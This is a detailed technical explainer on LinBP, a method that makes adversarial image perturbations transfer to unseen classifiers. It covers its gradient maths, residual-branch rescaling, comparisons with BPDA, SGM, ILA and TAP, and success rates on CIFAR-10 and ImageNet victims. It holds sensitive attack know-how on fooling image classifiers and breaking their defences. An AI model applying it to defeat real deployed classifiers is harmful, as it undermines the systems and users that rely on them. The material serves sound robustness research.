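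Suppose the image shows a cat. An accurate network may put most of its remaining probability on "dog", and LinBP will then push the image mainly towards "dog". If the damaged LinS network is nearly certain that the image shows a truck, LinS will push it mainly towards "truck". Other accurate networks probably also confuse cats with dogs more easily than with trucks, so the LinBP perturbation has a better chance of fooling them. This fits the view of Guo and colleagues that a source network that predicts poorly has gradients unlike those of the victim networks.

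The comparison is exact only for untuned LinS. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with them the directions and the lower masks.

VGG-19, the source network in the comparison of the two methods, also has a max-pooling layer at the end of each block. This layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, usually two by two. Wang and colleagues point out that its backward step sends the gradient only to the position of that value, so about three quarters of the positions receive no gradient.

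LinS deletes ReLUs from the forward pass, which changes the values that reach the max-pooling layers and therefore which positions hold the maximum. As a result, its gradient passes back through different positions than in LinBP, which uses the maxima from the original forward pass. The upper part of the LinS network is also not strictly linear, because max pooling is nonlinear.

If all the ReLU inputs in a max-pooling window are negative, the window holds only zeros after the ReLU, and the software selects one of them as the maximum by an arbitrary rule. This does not matter in standard backpropagation, because the ReLU mask zeroes the gradient at that position. Where LinBP omits the mask, the gradient passes through the arbitrarily selected position.

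The gap of about 27 to 29 points between LinBP and untuned LinS on the victim networks under FGSM may therefore have two sources, the error vector and the pooling routes. The error vector probably contributes more, given how much accuracy LinS loses, but Guo and colleagues compared only the complete methods. Feeding the accurate network's error vector into the backward pass of the untuned LinS network would separate the two effects.

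Some evidence suggests that the way max-pooling routes the gradient can affect transfer. Wang and colleagues replaced zeros in the max-pooling derivative with ones at varying probabilities. Transfer improved until the probability reached about 0.3, then declined but stayed above its level with the standard derivative. Their source model was a ResNet-50, whose only max-pooling layer is near the input, so the size of the effect may not carry over to VGG-19.

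### Why the result is not a gradient

The vector that the literature calls the "LinBP gradient" is in general not the gradient of any function. If $(F_1, F_2)$ is the gradient of a smooth function, then $\partial F_1/\partial x_2$ must equal $\partial F_2/\partial x_1$, because the function's second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation.

The worked example fails this test once it has a realistic loss. Let the network turn its score into a probability for the correct class with the logistic function, and use cross-entropy. The error is then a single number $g(f)$, which changes with the score. LinBP returns $g(f)\,(3, -2)$. Near the starting point the second unit is off and $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, so

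$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial x_2} = 3\,g'(f)\cdot 1 = 3g'(f), \qquad \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial x_1} = -2\,g'(f)\cdot 2 = -4g'(f).$$

Since $g'(f)$ is positive, the two sides differ. For the standard gradient, $g(f)\,(2,1)$, both sides equal $2g'(f)$.

At one image, if $v = W_k \cdots W_d\, g$ is held fixed, the LinBP vector in a plain feed-forward network is the exact gradient of $v^T a_{k-1}$, a weighted sum of the features that enter layer $k$. Each I-FGSM step with LinBP is meant to increase such a sum. The weights $v$ change whenever the error vector changes, so the steps are not in general ascent steps on a single function.

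A small LinBP step may therefore make the attack worse on the source network. If the true gradient is nonzero, a small enough step along it always increases the loss, and so does a small enough FGSM step, but a small LinBP step is not guaranteed to. If we swap the weights of the first unit in the example, so that it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$, the standard gradient of $f$ becomes $(1, 2)$ and the LinBP version becomes $(2, -1)$. The LinBP step lowers the first pixel and raises the second by the same small amount, which now raises the correct class's score until the second unit turns on. On this source network, the LinBP step does worse than the standard one at every step size in the range considered above.

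### The straight-through estimator and BPDA

Methods that use one function in the forward pass and another in the backward pass existed before 2020. For example, the straight-through estimator handles operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding, by applying them in the forward pass and treating them as the identity in the backward pass.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used the idea against defended classifiers. Some defences process the image before classification with a function $q$ that is not differentiable but changes the image little, so $q(x) \approx x$. An attacker can run $q$ normally in the forward pass and skip it in the backward pass. The paper's more general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), handles any layer without a useful derivative by using the real layer in the forward pass and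 the derivative of a similar, differentiable function in the backward pass. Together with two other techniques, BPDA completely broke six of the nine defences examined and partially broke one.

They also tried the substitution in both the forward and backward passes, as LinS does with ReLUs. This did not work at all against one defence, and against another it was many times less effective than changing the backward pass alone. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that the attack needs the true values of the loss. LinBP, which changes only the backward pass, similarly outperforms untuned LinS.

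In BPDA terms, the ReLU is the layer that LinBP replaces, and the identity is its approximation. The second reviewer asked Guo and colleagues to make this connection explicit. They did so in one sentence of the published paper, using BPDA to explain why LinBP sometimes has a higher success rate than the standard gradient even on the source network.

LinBP has exactly the form of BPDA, but BPDA's usual justification does not apply well to it. Athalye and colleagues found that slightly inaccurate gradients remain useful as long as the replacement function is similar to the original. The identity equals a ReLU for positive inputs, but for a negative input $z$ it is off by $|z|$. Guo and colleagues note that the masks can be very sparse in the later layers, where LinBP applies, meaning that most units are off. LinBP is closer to a case that Athalye and colleagues mention only in a footnote, using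 BPDA to get a more useful gradient from an already differentiable network.

BPDA alone also does not explain why LinBP can beat the true gradient on the source model. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) assumes the opposite, that PGD with a substitute backward pass should not outperform PGD with the true gradient if a network's gradients work properly. The true gradient always did better in its test on two images, a panda and a frog, and the paper takes this as a sign that its networks' gradients work.

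At least for FGSM, the worked example suggests a simpler explanation for LinBP's success on VGG-19 than the faulty gradients implied by that reasoning. The true gradient can be correct at the image and still give a poor direction for a step large enough to switch units on and off. Athalye and colleagues also list a one-step attack that beats an iterated one as a warning sign of faulty gradients, but on VGG-19 the iterated attack is stronger by a wide margin.

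Tools that already existed for BPDA could also be used to implement LinBP. The attack library *advertorch v0.1* (2019) includes a wrapper that keeps a component's forward pass and replaces its backward pass with that of another function. The library's example wraps a defence and substitutes the identity. Wrapping the upper ReLUs in the same way would give the basic LinBP rule.

### Computing cost

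LinBP needs one forward and one backward pass per attack step, like the standard gradient. Guo and colleagues say it is more efficient than the baseline because it omits some of the ReLUs. It skips them only in the backward pass, where each one would multiply the gradient by zeros and ones. Convolutions take most of the computing time and remain in both passes, so LinBP probably saves little time. One of the paper's reviewers said the method adds no significant overhead.

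Athalye and colleagues warn that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step is inexact. But in the published comparisons, Guo and colleagues ran LinBP for the same number of iterations as the I-FGSM baseline.

LinBP takes much less computation than LinS because it needs no fine-tuning. It takes more computation in residual networks, where it also rescales the gradient in each modified block. This requires computing the size of the residual branch's gradient both with and without the mask.

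## Where the linear part begins, and how residual branches are rescaled

The attacker has to choose LinBP's start layer $k$ for each source network. If the network has skip connections, the attacker also has to correct for the extra gradient that passes through when the masks are removed.

### The choice of start layer

Guo and colleagues ignore the masks in the last two convolutional blocks of VGG-19, which contain eight of its 16 convolutional layers, and in the last eight of ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks. LinBP therefore changes roughly the upper half of the backward pass in both networks.

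This position does not come from the linearity hypothesis. It comes from a competing method, the intermediate level attack (ILA), which *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) introduced. ILA starts from an existing adversarial example with perturbation $r_0$ and looks at how it has changed the activations $h$ of one hidden layer. It then searches for a perturbation $r$ within the budget that pushes the activations further in the same direction:

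$$\max_{r}\; v^T\big(h(x+r)-h(x)\big), \qquad v = h(x+r_0)-h(x).$$

Guo and colleagues chose ILA's layer by ILA's guideline and started LinBP at the same layer to keep the comparison fair. The choice is plausible for LinBP too, because at any one image LinBP also follows the gradient of a weighted sum of hidden activations. The methods differ only in the weights, which ILA takes from an earlier adversarial example and LinBP computes from the error vector and the upper layers. An attacker can also use the guideline in practice, since ILA's layer can be selected on the source network without knowledge of the victim models.

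The fourth reviewer asked Guo and colleagues why they had changed only the last two blocks of VGG-19, what would happen with more layers, and why the first blocks could not be used. To test the effect of position, the paper varies where the linear part begins in VGG-19 and ResNet-50, varies the position used for ILA in the same way, and measures transfer to three victim networks on each dataset. Both methods' success depended on the position. At the preferred positions, LinBP matched or outperformed ILA. Guo and colleagues give no theoretical reason for these positions, but the backward rule suggests some.

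If the linear part starts too late, LinBP differs little from the standard gradient, and at $k=d$ the two are identical because there are no masks left to ignore. Each time the start moves one layer towards the input, gradient also passes through that layer's inactive units. The first few moves may matter most, because the later layers have sparse masks and the standard gradient discards the most there.

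This also suggests why linearising only the first blocks would be less promising. The backward pass starts at the output, so the sparse masks in the upper layers would remove most of the gradient before it reached the linear part. Guo and colleagues do not report testing this variant.

If the linear part starts too early, the classifier stays accurate, unlike in LinS, but the gradient loses information about the image. In a plain network with $k=1$, the gradient is a mixture of fixed pixel patterns, one for each wrong class, and the error vector sets only their proportions. On CIFAR-10, every cat image would get a mixture of the same nine patterns, although its 3,072 pixel values could vary independently. Two cat images with the same class probabilities would get the same gradient, however different they looked. (In VGG-19 the max-pooling layers would preserve some dependence on the image.)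 Such a perturbation might still fool some networks, but it would not be adapted to the content of the image, because that requires the masks below layer $k$.

Starting the linear part earlier also adds more paths that are closed in the source network at the current image, meaning that at least one ReLU on the path is off. If half the units in every layer are on, only one in 65,536 paths through sixteen ReLU layers is open. Almost all the paths in a LinBP gradient through all sixteen layers would therefore be closed, and many would pass through units that no perturbation within the budget could switch on.

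Starting the linear part at a middle layer also fits what is known about hidden features. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on hidden layers and cites earlier evidence that intermediate features are similar across networks. If so, a perturbation that disturbs these features in the source network has a fair chance of disturbing them in a victim network too. The paper also notes that maximising the change in these features works poorly, because only some of them matter for the classification. The upper layers are needed to identify those features, and LinBP does this through the weights that the linear backward pass through those layers assigns to each feature.

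None of this determines $k$ exactly, so choosing it for a new source network requires either ILA's guideline or a search. The code Wang, Tong and He released with their study of the backward pass includes LinBP as a baseline and lets the user choose the first modified layer.

### The derivative of a residual block

VGG-19 is a single chain of layers, so the start layer is all there is to set. In a residual network, the input $u_i$ of each block takes two routes. The skip connection carries it forward unchanged, while the residual branch sends it through weights and a ReLU. The block adds the results:

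$$u_{i+1} = u_i + W_{i+1}^T\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i^T u_i).$$

Let $v = \partial L/\partial u_{i+1}$ be the gradient that arrives from the later layers. The skip connection passes $v$ back as it is. The branch multiplies it by $W_{i+1}$, then by the mask $M_i$, then by $W_i$. At the block's input the two parts add up:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = v + W_i M_i W_{i+1} v = (1 + W_i M_i W_{i+1})\,v,$$

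where 1 stands for the identity matrix. Ignoring the mask turns this into

$$(1 + W_i W_{i+1})\,v.$$

FGSM and I-FGSM use only the signs of the gradient, so making the gradient five times as long in a plain chain would not change the attack. In a residual block, however, the branch's vector is added to another vector, so its length affects how much it contributes to the sum.

Each hidden unit in the branch contributes a vector, and the mask removes the contributions of the units that are off. Suppose a share $s$ of the units is on and all contributions have similar lengths. If the contributions point in roughly the same direction, dropping the mask makes the branch's vector $1/s$ times as long. If their directions are unrelated, it becomes about $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as long. A fivefold increase would require a mask with 20% of its units on if the contributions are aligned, and 4% if they are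 unrelated. The contributions could also partly cancel, so growth is likely with a sparse mask but not certain.

Guo and colleagues write that removing a sparse mask results in less gradient flow through the skip connections, and their third reviewer asked them to explain this. Taken literally, the phrase is misleading. The skip connection still passes back all of $v$, but $v$ makes up a smaller share of the total gradient.

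In a made-up example, the skip connection contributes a vector of length 1, and the branch contributes one of length 0.2 with the mask and 1.0 without it. The skip connection's share of the summed lengths is then $1/1.2$, or 83%, with the mask and $1/2$, or 50%, without it. The shift compounds over several blocks, so if all eight modified blocks behaved like this one, the route that uses only skip connections would account for $1/1.2^8$, or 23%, of the summed lengths of all routes with the masks and $1/2^8$, or 0.4%, without them.

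### Rescaling the branch

To prevent this, Guo and colleagues multiply the linear branch by a number $\alpha_i$ and use

$$1 + \alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\|W_i M_i W_{i+1}\|_2}{\|W_i W_{i+1}\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the size of the branch's derivative with the mask, and the denominator is its size without the mask. In the example, $\alpha_i = 0.2/1.0 = 0.2$, which returns the branch to a length of 0.2 and the skip connection's share to 83%. If every unit in the branch is on, the mask is the identity, $\alpha_i$ is 1, and the block's backward pass is the standard one.

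Rescaling restores the length of the branch's gradient but not its direction. In the example, the skip connection could pass back $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the branch $(0.2, 0)$ with the mask and $(0.6, 0.8)$ without it. The standard gradient is the sum $(1.0, -0.6)$. Dropping the mask without rescaling gives $(1.4, 0.2)$, which changes the sign of the second entry. With $\alpha_i = 0.2$, the branch becomes $(0.12, 0.16)$ and the sum $(0.92, -0.44)$. The branch no longer outweighs the skip connection in the second entry, so the signs match those of the standard gradient again. The units that are off still influence the gradient, since the rescaled branch points about 53 degrees away from the masked one.

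Applying the formula literally requires the norms of two matrices, which is impractical in a large network. In the third stage of ResNet-50, a block's output has about 200,000 entries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the derivative of one block would have about 40 billion. One can instead send the incoming vector $v$ back through the branch twice, once with the mask and once without, and divide the lengths of the two results. This fits Guo and colleagues' description of $\alpha_i$ as specific to each layer and determined automatically by the gradients. Computed this way, $\alpha_i$ changes with the image and from one attack step to the next. In Wang, Tong and He's code, the option named "alpha" sets the attack's step size, not $\alpha_i$.

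The third reviewer also asked what happens when $\alpha_i$ is fixed at 1 for all layers. Guo and colleagues had run that comparison but left it out of the published paper. With ResNet-50 as the source, I-FGSM as the base attack and a budget of 0.1, the average success rate on the ImageNet victims was 96.89% with rescaling and 81.36% without. Ordinary I-FGSM reaches 63.08% in this setting, so LinBP still helps without rescaling, but nearly half of its 34-point gain depends on it.

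So LinBP's success on ResNet-50 is not due to linearity alone. The comparison covers one source network at the largest perturbation budget, which the first reviewer thought too large for a main result. It also does not show that this formula for $\alpha_i$ is needed, because a constant factor below 1 in every block might have worked just as well.

### Which ReLUs LinBP ignores in a ResNet

The formula for the residual block leaves out the ReLU that follows the addition in a ResNet. The skip connection and the branch both pass through this ReLU. Guo and colleagues ignore only the masks inside the branch, "for simplicity". The ReLU after the addition keeps its mask, which sets the same entries of the gradient to zero on both routes.

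Each residual branch in ResNet-50 has three convolutions with two ReLUs between them, so the blocks are slightly longer than the formula suggests. If LinBP ignores both ReLUs, it drops 16 of the 24 ReLU masks in the last eight blocks. The other eight still depend on the image, so the upper half of the network is not linear in the backward pass, whereas in VGG-19 it is linear apart from the pooling. The exact start layer may therefore matter less than in a plain network, though the published sweep was not designed to separate the ReLUs inside the branches from the others.

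### The skip gradient method

The worry about the skip connection's share comes from the skip gradient method (SGM), which Wu and colleagues proposed earlier in 2020 and which the 2024 paper by Wang, Mo and colleagues extends. SGM keeps all the ReLU masks. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 whenever it passes back through a residual branch, and leaves the skip connection alone. (The SGM paper writes $\gamma$ for this number.) For three blocks with branch derivatives $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$, the gradient passes back through

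$$(1+\lambda F_1)(1+\lambda F_2)(1+\lambda F_3).$$

Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one for each route through the blocks. The route that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight, a route through one branch is scaled by $\lambda$, and the route through all three is scaled by $\lambda^3$. SGM therefore gives short routes more relative weight, and the effect grows with network depth. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and eight blocks, the route through every branch keeps $1/256$ of its weight.

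An experiment on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet motivated SGM. Wang, Mo and colleagues attacked the network with I-FGSM on 5,000 images at a budget of 16/255 and tested the resulting images on a VGG-19. At each of the last three blocks, they let the gradient through only the skip connection or only the branch. When the gradient bypassed the last two branches, the success rate on the VGG-19 rose from 52.52% to 62.10%. They conclude that the gradient through skip connections carries more transferable information. But they say the success rate would fall if the gradient used only skip connections, because too little information about the input would remain, so SGM shrinks the branches instead of removing them.

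SGM and LinBP thus change different things about the branch. SGM makes its vector shorter and leaves its direction alone, while LinBP with rescaling changes the direction and keeps the length. That makes them easy to combine. Guo and colleagues multiply the two factors in each modified block:

$$1 + \lambda\,\alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}.$$

The table applies each rule to the earlier example, where the skip connection contributes a length of 1.

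| Backward rule | Derivative of the block | Length of the branch | Skip connection's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1 + W_i M_i W_{i+1}$ | 0.2 | 83% |
| Linear, not rescaled | $1 + W_i W_{i+1}$ | 1.0 | 50% |
| LinBP | $1 + \alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}$ | 0.2 | 83% |
| SGM, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $1 + \lambda W_i M_i W_{i+1}$ | 0.1 | 91% |
| LinBP with SGM, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $1 + \lambda\alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}$ | 0.1 | 91% |

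Guo and colleagues tried $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and both improved on LinBP alone. Rescaling by $\alpha_i$ restores the proportions of the standard gradient, which undoes a side effect of dropping the masks. Those proportions are not the best for transfer, however, because giving the skip connection still more weight helps further.

Unlike $\alpha_i$, the factor $\lambda$ has to be chosen. For SGM on its own, Guo and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the results for the best one, which favours SGM in their comparison with LinBP.

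### Inception and other branched networks

Unlike SGM in its original form, LinBP does not need skip connections, which the first reviewer counted in its favour. But networks without skip connections can still have branches that need balancing. Wang, Mo and colleagues describe a basic block of Inception v3 as four parallel paths: a single convolution, a pooling step followed by a convolution, two convolutions in a row, and three in a row. The gradient at the block's input is the sum of the gradients from these four paths.

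Every path here contains ReLUs, so dropping the masks changes the gradients along all four, probably most along the longest. If each missing mask made the gradient five times as long, the gradient along the path with three convolutions would grow 25 times as much as the gradient along the path with one. Guo and colleagues say only that they treat networks with more branches "in a similar spirit" to residual blocks. The natural extension is to scale each path's gradient back to the length it has with the masks before adding the four together.

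Wang, Mo and colleagues extend SGM to such blocks on the principle that a gradient should shrink more when it passes through more modules. They had already found this pattern in vision transformers, image classifiers whose blocks contain an attention module and a small feed-forward network, each with its own skip connection. There, a gradient is multiplied by $\lambda$ for each module it passes through, so by $\lambda^2$ if it passes through both. In an Inception block, the same principle would most reduce the gradients along the long paths, which dropping the masks is likely to enlarge most.

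## How far transfer improved in the original experiments

Dropping ReLU masks is only worthwhile if the resulting images fool more networks that the attacker can't access. In 2020, Guo and colleagues measured this on ten victim networks, five for each of two datasets, and compared LinBP with three rival methods then available.

### Networks, images and running time

On CIFAR-10, the source network is VGG-19, as in the comparison with LinS. The victims are the three from that comparison (WRN, ResNeXt and DenseNet), GDAS (an architecture found by automatic search) and a 272-layer PyramidNet trained with heavy data augmentation and regularisation. PyramidNet is the most accurate of the five victims, at 98.44%. On ImageNet, the source is a ResNet-50 with 76.15% accuracy. The victims are Inception v3, DenseNet, MobileNet v2, SENet and PNASNet, with accuracies from 71.88% for MobileNet to 82.90%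 for PNASNet.

For each dataset, all methods attack the same 5,000 images, which every victim model classifies correctly before the attack. Such images are probably easier to classify than average, and so perhaps harder to attack. On ImageNet, the adversarial examples also have to remain effective after each victim's input processing. For DenseNet, the image is resized to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped to the central 224 by 224.

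I-FGSM moves each pixel by one grey level per step. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 grey levels, so a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit in eight steps. The remaining steps, out of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on ImageNet, affect only the pixels whose derivatives change sign.

### The rival methods

One competing method, SGM, shrinks the gradient through residual branches, so it applies only to the ResNet-50. The other two work on hidden layers. TAP, from *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* by Zhou, Hou and colleagues, adds rewards for changing the features in many layers at once and for keeping the perturbation smooth. ILA strengthens the effect that a finished adversarial example already has on one layer.

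ILA is based on the idea that larger disturbances tend to transfer better. The budget limits the size of the disturbance in the image but not directly in a hidden layer, so the attack can make the hidden-layer disturbance larger by letting its direction be less accurate. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* gives a guideline for choosing the layer. The attacker runs ILA once for each candidate layer and measures how much it enlarges the disturbance at every layer, compared with the original adversarial example. The best choice is usually the latest layer at which the enlargement still peaks.

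Guo and colleagues suggest that ILA may also benefit from linearity, because its objective leaves out the upper layers, the softmax and the cross-entropy loss, which are all nonlinear. They did not test this idea.

TAP, SGM and LinBP ran for as many iterations as plain I-FGSM. ILA ran for another 100 iterations after I-FGSM had finished, because this worked better than its default of ten. The table gives the average success rates on the victim models with I-FGSM as the base attack.

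| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.05 | CIFAR-10, 0.03 | ImageNet, 0.05 | ImageNet, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM alone | 71.24% | 51.53% | 38.64% | 22.18% |
| TAP | 88.24% | 73.93% | 64.12% | 33.78% |
| ILA | 90.28% | 73.54% | 67.76% | 40.98% |
| SGM | not applicable | not applicable | 52.12% | 32.03% |
| LinBP | 92.82% | 78.38% | 75.53% | 46.24% |

LinBP also has the highest success rate on each of the ten victims at all three main budgets (0.1, 0.05 and 0.03). Some leads are small. On PyramidNet at a budget of 0.03, LinBP reaches 41.30% and TAP 40.00%, while plain I-FGSM reaches 16.60%. PyramidNet is by far the hardest CIFAR-10 victim; LinBP fools each of the other four at least 77% of the time. On ImageNet at the same budget, LinBP succeeds about 64% of the time on DenseNet and MobileNet but only about 30% on Inception v3 and PNASNet.

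### One step and many steps

The size of the gain depends heavily on the base attack. Besides FGSM and I-FGSM, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) report results for PGD with randomness at every step and for DI²-FGSM in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples (Supplementary Material)*. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe DI²-FGSM in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. Before computing the gradient at each step, the attack randomly resizes the image and pads it with zeros, with a set probability, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. Guo and colleagues used a version with momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one.

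| Dataset | Base attack | Standard gradient | LinBP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 35.63% | 49.15% | 13.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | I-FGSM | 51.53% | 78.38% | 26.85 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 26.24% | 28.60% | 2.36 |
| ImageNet | I-FGSM | 22.18% | 46.24% | 24.06 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 29.78% | 55.91% | 26.13 |
| ImageNet | DI²-FGSM | 33.54% | 52.88% | 19.34 |

These are success rates averaged over the victim models at a perturbation budget of 0.03. On ImageNet, LinBP adds only about 118 successes per 5,000 images to FGSM but more than doubles the success rate of I-FGSM. The difference is larger at a budget of 0.05, where LinBP adds 3.36 percentage points to FGSM's success rate and 36.89 to I-FGSM's.

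With a single step on ImageNet and a perturbation limit of 0.03, none of the competing methods improves on FGSM. ILA and SGM lower its average success rate by about two percentage points, and TAP leaves it unchanged because one-step TAP is the same attack as FGSM. TAP adds a reward for moving the image's features away from their original values, but the features have not moved before the first step, so the reward gives no direction for that step.

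On CIFAR-10, ILA is slightly ahead of LinBP with FGSM at a budget of 0.03, at 50.68% against 49.15%, and it keeps a small lead at the two larger budgets. ILA needs a finished FGSM example to start from, so it takes two steps where LinBP takes one. The third reviewer of Guo and colleagues' paper asked for a two-step version of LinBP to make the comparison fair. That version reached 52.95% at 0.03 and also beat ILA at the two larger budgets.

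LinBP also reverses the order of FGSM and I-FGSM on ImageNet. At 0.03, FGSM leads by four points with the standard gradient. With LinBP, I-FGSM leads by almost 18 points and is ahead on all five victim models. Kurakin and colleagues had concluded in 2016 that single-step methods are the best choice for black-box attacks. Zhou and colleagues had already disputed this, arguing that iterated attacks transfer well if the gradients are properly guided. The LinBP results support their argument.

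### Why iteration may gain more

Nobody has isolated the reason why LinBP helps iterated attacks more, so the explanations here are conjectures.

I-FGSM may have more room to improve. Xie and colleagues argue that a single step underfits the source network because the linear approximation is crude, while many steps overfit by reaching poor local maxima that suit only that network. If LinBP reduces this overfitting, it should help I-FGSM more than FGSM. This explanation fits the ImageNet results at the smallest budget. It fits the CIFAR-10 results less well, because plain I-FGSM already transfers much better than FGSM there and LinBP still helps it more.

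Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) offer a more specific explanation in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They divide the perturbation into regions and measure the interaction between each pair, which is the rise in loss from perturbing both regions together minus the sum of the rises from perturbing each alone. According to their proofs, multi-step attacks generally produce larger interactions than single-step attacks and transfer less well, and LinBP is one of twelve methods that reduce interactions. LinBP might therefore help I-FGSM more because I-FGSM has larger interactions to reduce, but this inference is a conjecture.

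The backward rule suggests another reason. The standard gradient may never push I-FGSM to switch on a unit that is off, however many steps it takes. When LinBP switches one on, the next forward pass includes the unit's effect, and I-FGSM can adjust its later steps. FGSM can't adjust because it takes only one step. The theory of Li and colleagues also favours LinBP when an attack takes many small steps, though only in a two-layer model with random weights.

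Rescaling might explain why the FGSM gain is much smaller on the ResNet-50 than on VGG-19. With rescaling, LinBP may change the sign of the derivative at relatively few pixels in any one step, but these changes could add up over 300 steps. Counting the changed signs in both source networks would test this, although the two experiments also differ in their datasets and victims.

On CIFAR-10 at 0.03, LinBP reaches 49.15% after one step, 52.95% after two and 78.38% after a hundred, so most of the increase comes after the second step. There is no two-step result for the standard gradient, so it is unclear when LinBP's lead over it starts to grow.

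### Stronger base attacks and the missing momentum baseline

LinBP and randomness seem to help in different ways. With LinBP on ImageNet, replacing I-FGSM with randomised PGD raises the average success rate from 46.24% to 55.91% at 0.03, and from 75.53% to 82.27% at 0.05. The results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point for each victim over five runs.

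LinBP also changes which base attack works best. With the standard gradient, DI²-FGSM transfers better than PGD at all three budgets, but with LinBP, PGD transfers better at 0.05 and 0.03. An attacker who chooses a base attack based on standard-gradient results may therefore choose the wrong one for LinBP.

The first reviewer of Guo and colleagues' paper objected that I-FGSM was too weak a baseline. Adding momentum takes almost no extra computation and makes the examples transfer much better. In earlier experiments by Xie and colleagues, with examples built on Inception v3, momentum alone raised the success rate of I-FGSM against Inception v4 from 14.8% to 36.6%. Random resizing and padding alone raised it to 35.5%, and combining them with momentum raised it to 63.9%.

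The DI²-FGSM results partly address the objection, because that baseline includes momentum and LinBP improves it by 19 to 28 points, depending on the budget. But neither the paper nor its supplement tests momentum alone. The later experiments by Wang, Tong and He included I-FGSM with momentum, and the LinBP rule helped there too.

Guo and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 and an Inception v3 together, with average success rates of 98.17%, 78.94% and 49.42% at the three main budgets. They give no figures for the same pair without LinBP, so how much LinBP helped in this attack is unknown.

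### Smaller budgets and other source networks

The first reviewer thought a budget of 0.1 was unusually large and asked for results at 16/255, 8/255 and 4/255. A budget of 0.1 allows changes of more than 25 grey levels, and on CIFAR-10 it makes attacks so easy that the best methods are hard to tell apart. With I-FGSM, ILA reaches a success rate of 98.62% and LinBP 99.11%. On ImageNet, LinBP leads ILA by under four points at 0.1 and by almost eight at 0.05, so the large budget raises the success rates, but LinBP's lead does not depend on it.

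The same reviewer and the fourth wanted more than one source network per dataset. The supplement adds a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and an Inception v3 for ImageNet. It uses PGD as the base attack throughout, and the table shows average success rates on the victim models at the largest and smallest of the requested budgets.

| Source network | Budget | PGD alone | ILA | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (CIFAR-10) | 16/255 | 86.54% | 94.75% | 97.94% |
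| VGG-19 (CIFAR-10) | 4/255 | 27.90% | 40.75% | 46.42% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 16/255 | 87.58% | 91.66% | 92.01% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 4/255 | 32.42% | 40.55% | 45.64% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 16/255 | 59.46% | 72.43% | 89.75% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 4/255 | 12.65% | 17.57% | 22.66% |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 16/255 | 44.11% | 78.96% | 87.32% |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 4/255 | 12.07% | 22.96% | 19.90% |

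LinBP improves the average in every row, so it also helps with source networks other than the original two. At 4/255 on ImageNet, however, about four in five attacks still fail.

With Inception v3 as the source at 4/255, ILA does better than LinBP on all five victims. LinBP also fools Inception v3 itself less often than plain PGD in this setting, at 96.28% compared with 99.96%. One possible reason is that a small budget leaves little room to switch on units that are off, so the paths LinBP adds to the gradient are more likely to mislead the attack. This cannot be the whole explanation, since LinBP still leads at the same budget when ResNet-50 is the source.

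For ResNet-18 at 16/255, LinBP has a higher average success rate than plain PGD but transfers slightly worse to WRN, ResNeXt and DenseNet, by between 0.3 and 1.7 points. Its average is higher mainly because it succeeds 78.48% of the time on PyramidNet, compared with 54.28% for PGD. This difference accounts for about nine tenths of the net gain across the six victims, including VGG-19. The other victims are already easy to fool at this budget, so LinBP has little room to improve. At 4/255, it improves on PGD for all six.

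After reading the authors' reply, the first reviewer of Guo and colleagues' paper still wanted the results for smaller budgets and extra source networks in the main tables. The published version leaves them in the supplement and keeps a budget of 0.1 in the main tables, though its conclusion quotes a result at 0.05. The meta-review reports a consensus that the experiments were complete and robust enough.

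### Combining LinBP with ILA and SGM

ILA can start from an adversarial example made with LinBP. With I-FGSM on the ResNet-50 at 0.05, this combination has an average success rate of 83.62%, compared with 75.53% for LinBP alone and 67.76% for ILA alone. ILA's success depends on the direction it starts with, so LinBP examples seem to provide a better direction than ordinary I-FGSM examples.

Adding SGM to LinBP gives a smaller gain, to 78.88% with the better of the two decay factors that Guo and colleagues tried. All three methods together reach 84.72%, only 1.1 points more than LinBP with ILA. At 0.03, SGM still adds 3.5 points to LinBP with ILA, bringing the result to 57.64%.

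Combining LinBP with randomised PGD is simpler and comes close, at 82.27% and 55.91% for the two budgets. It needs neither ILA's extra iterations nor a decay factor. Guo and colleagues do not report PGD with all three methods, so it is unclear whether the gains add up.

### Victims trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to a network's training data. In the ensemble version, the examples come from other networks, which makes it a natural defence against transfer. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that Inception networks trained this way resist examples transferred from networks not used in their training.

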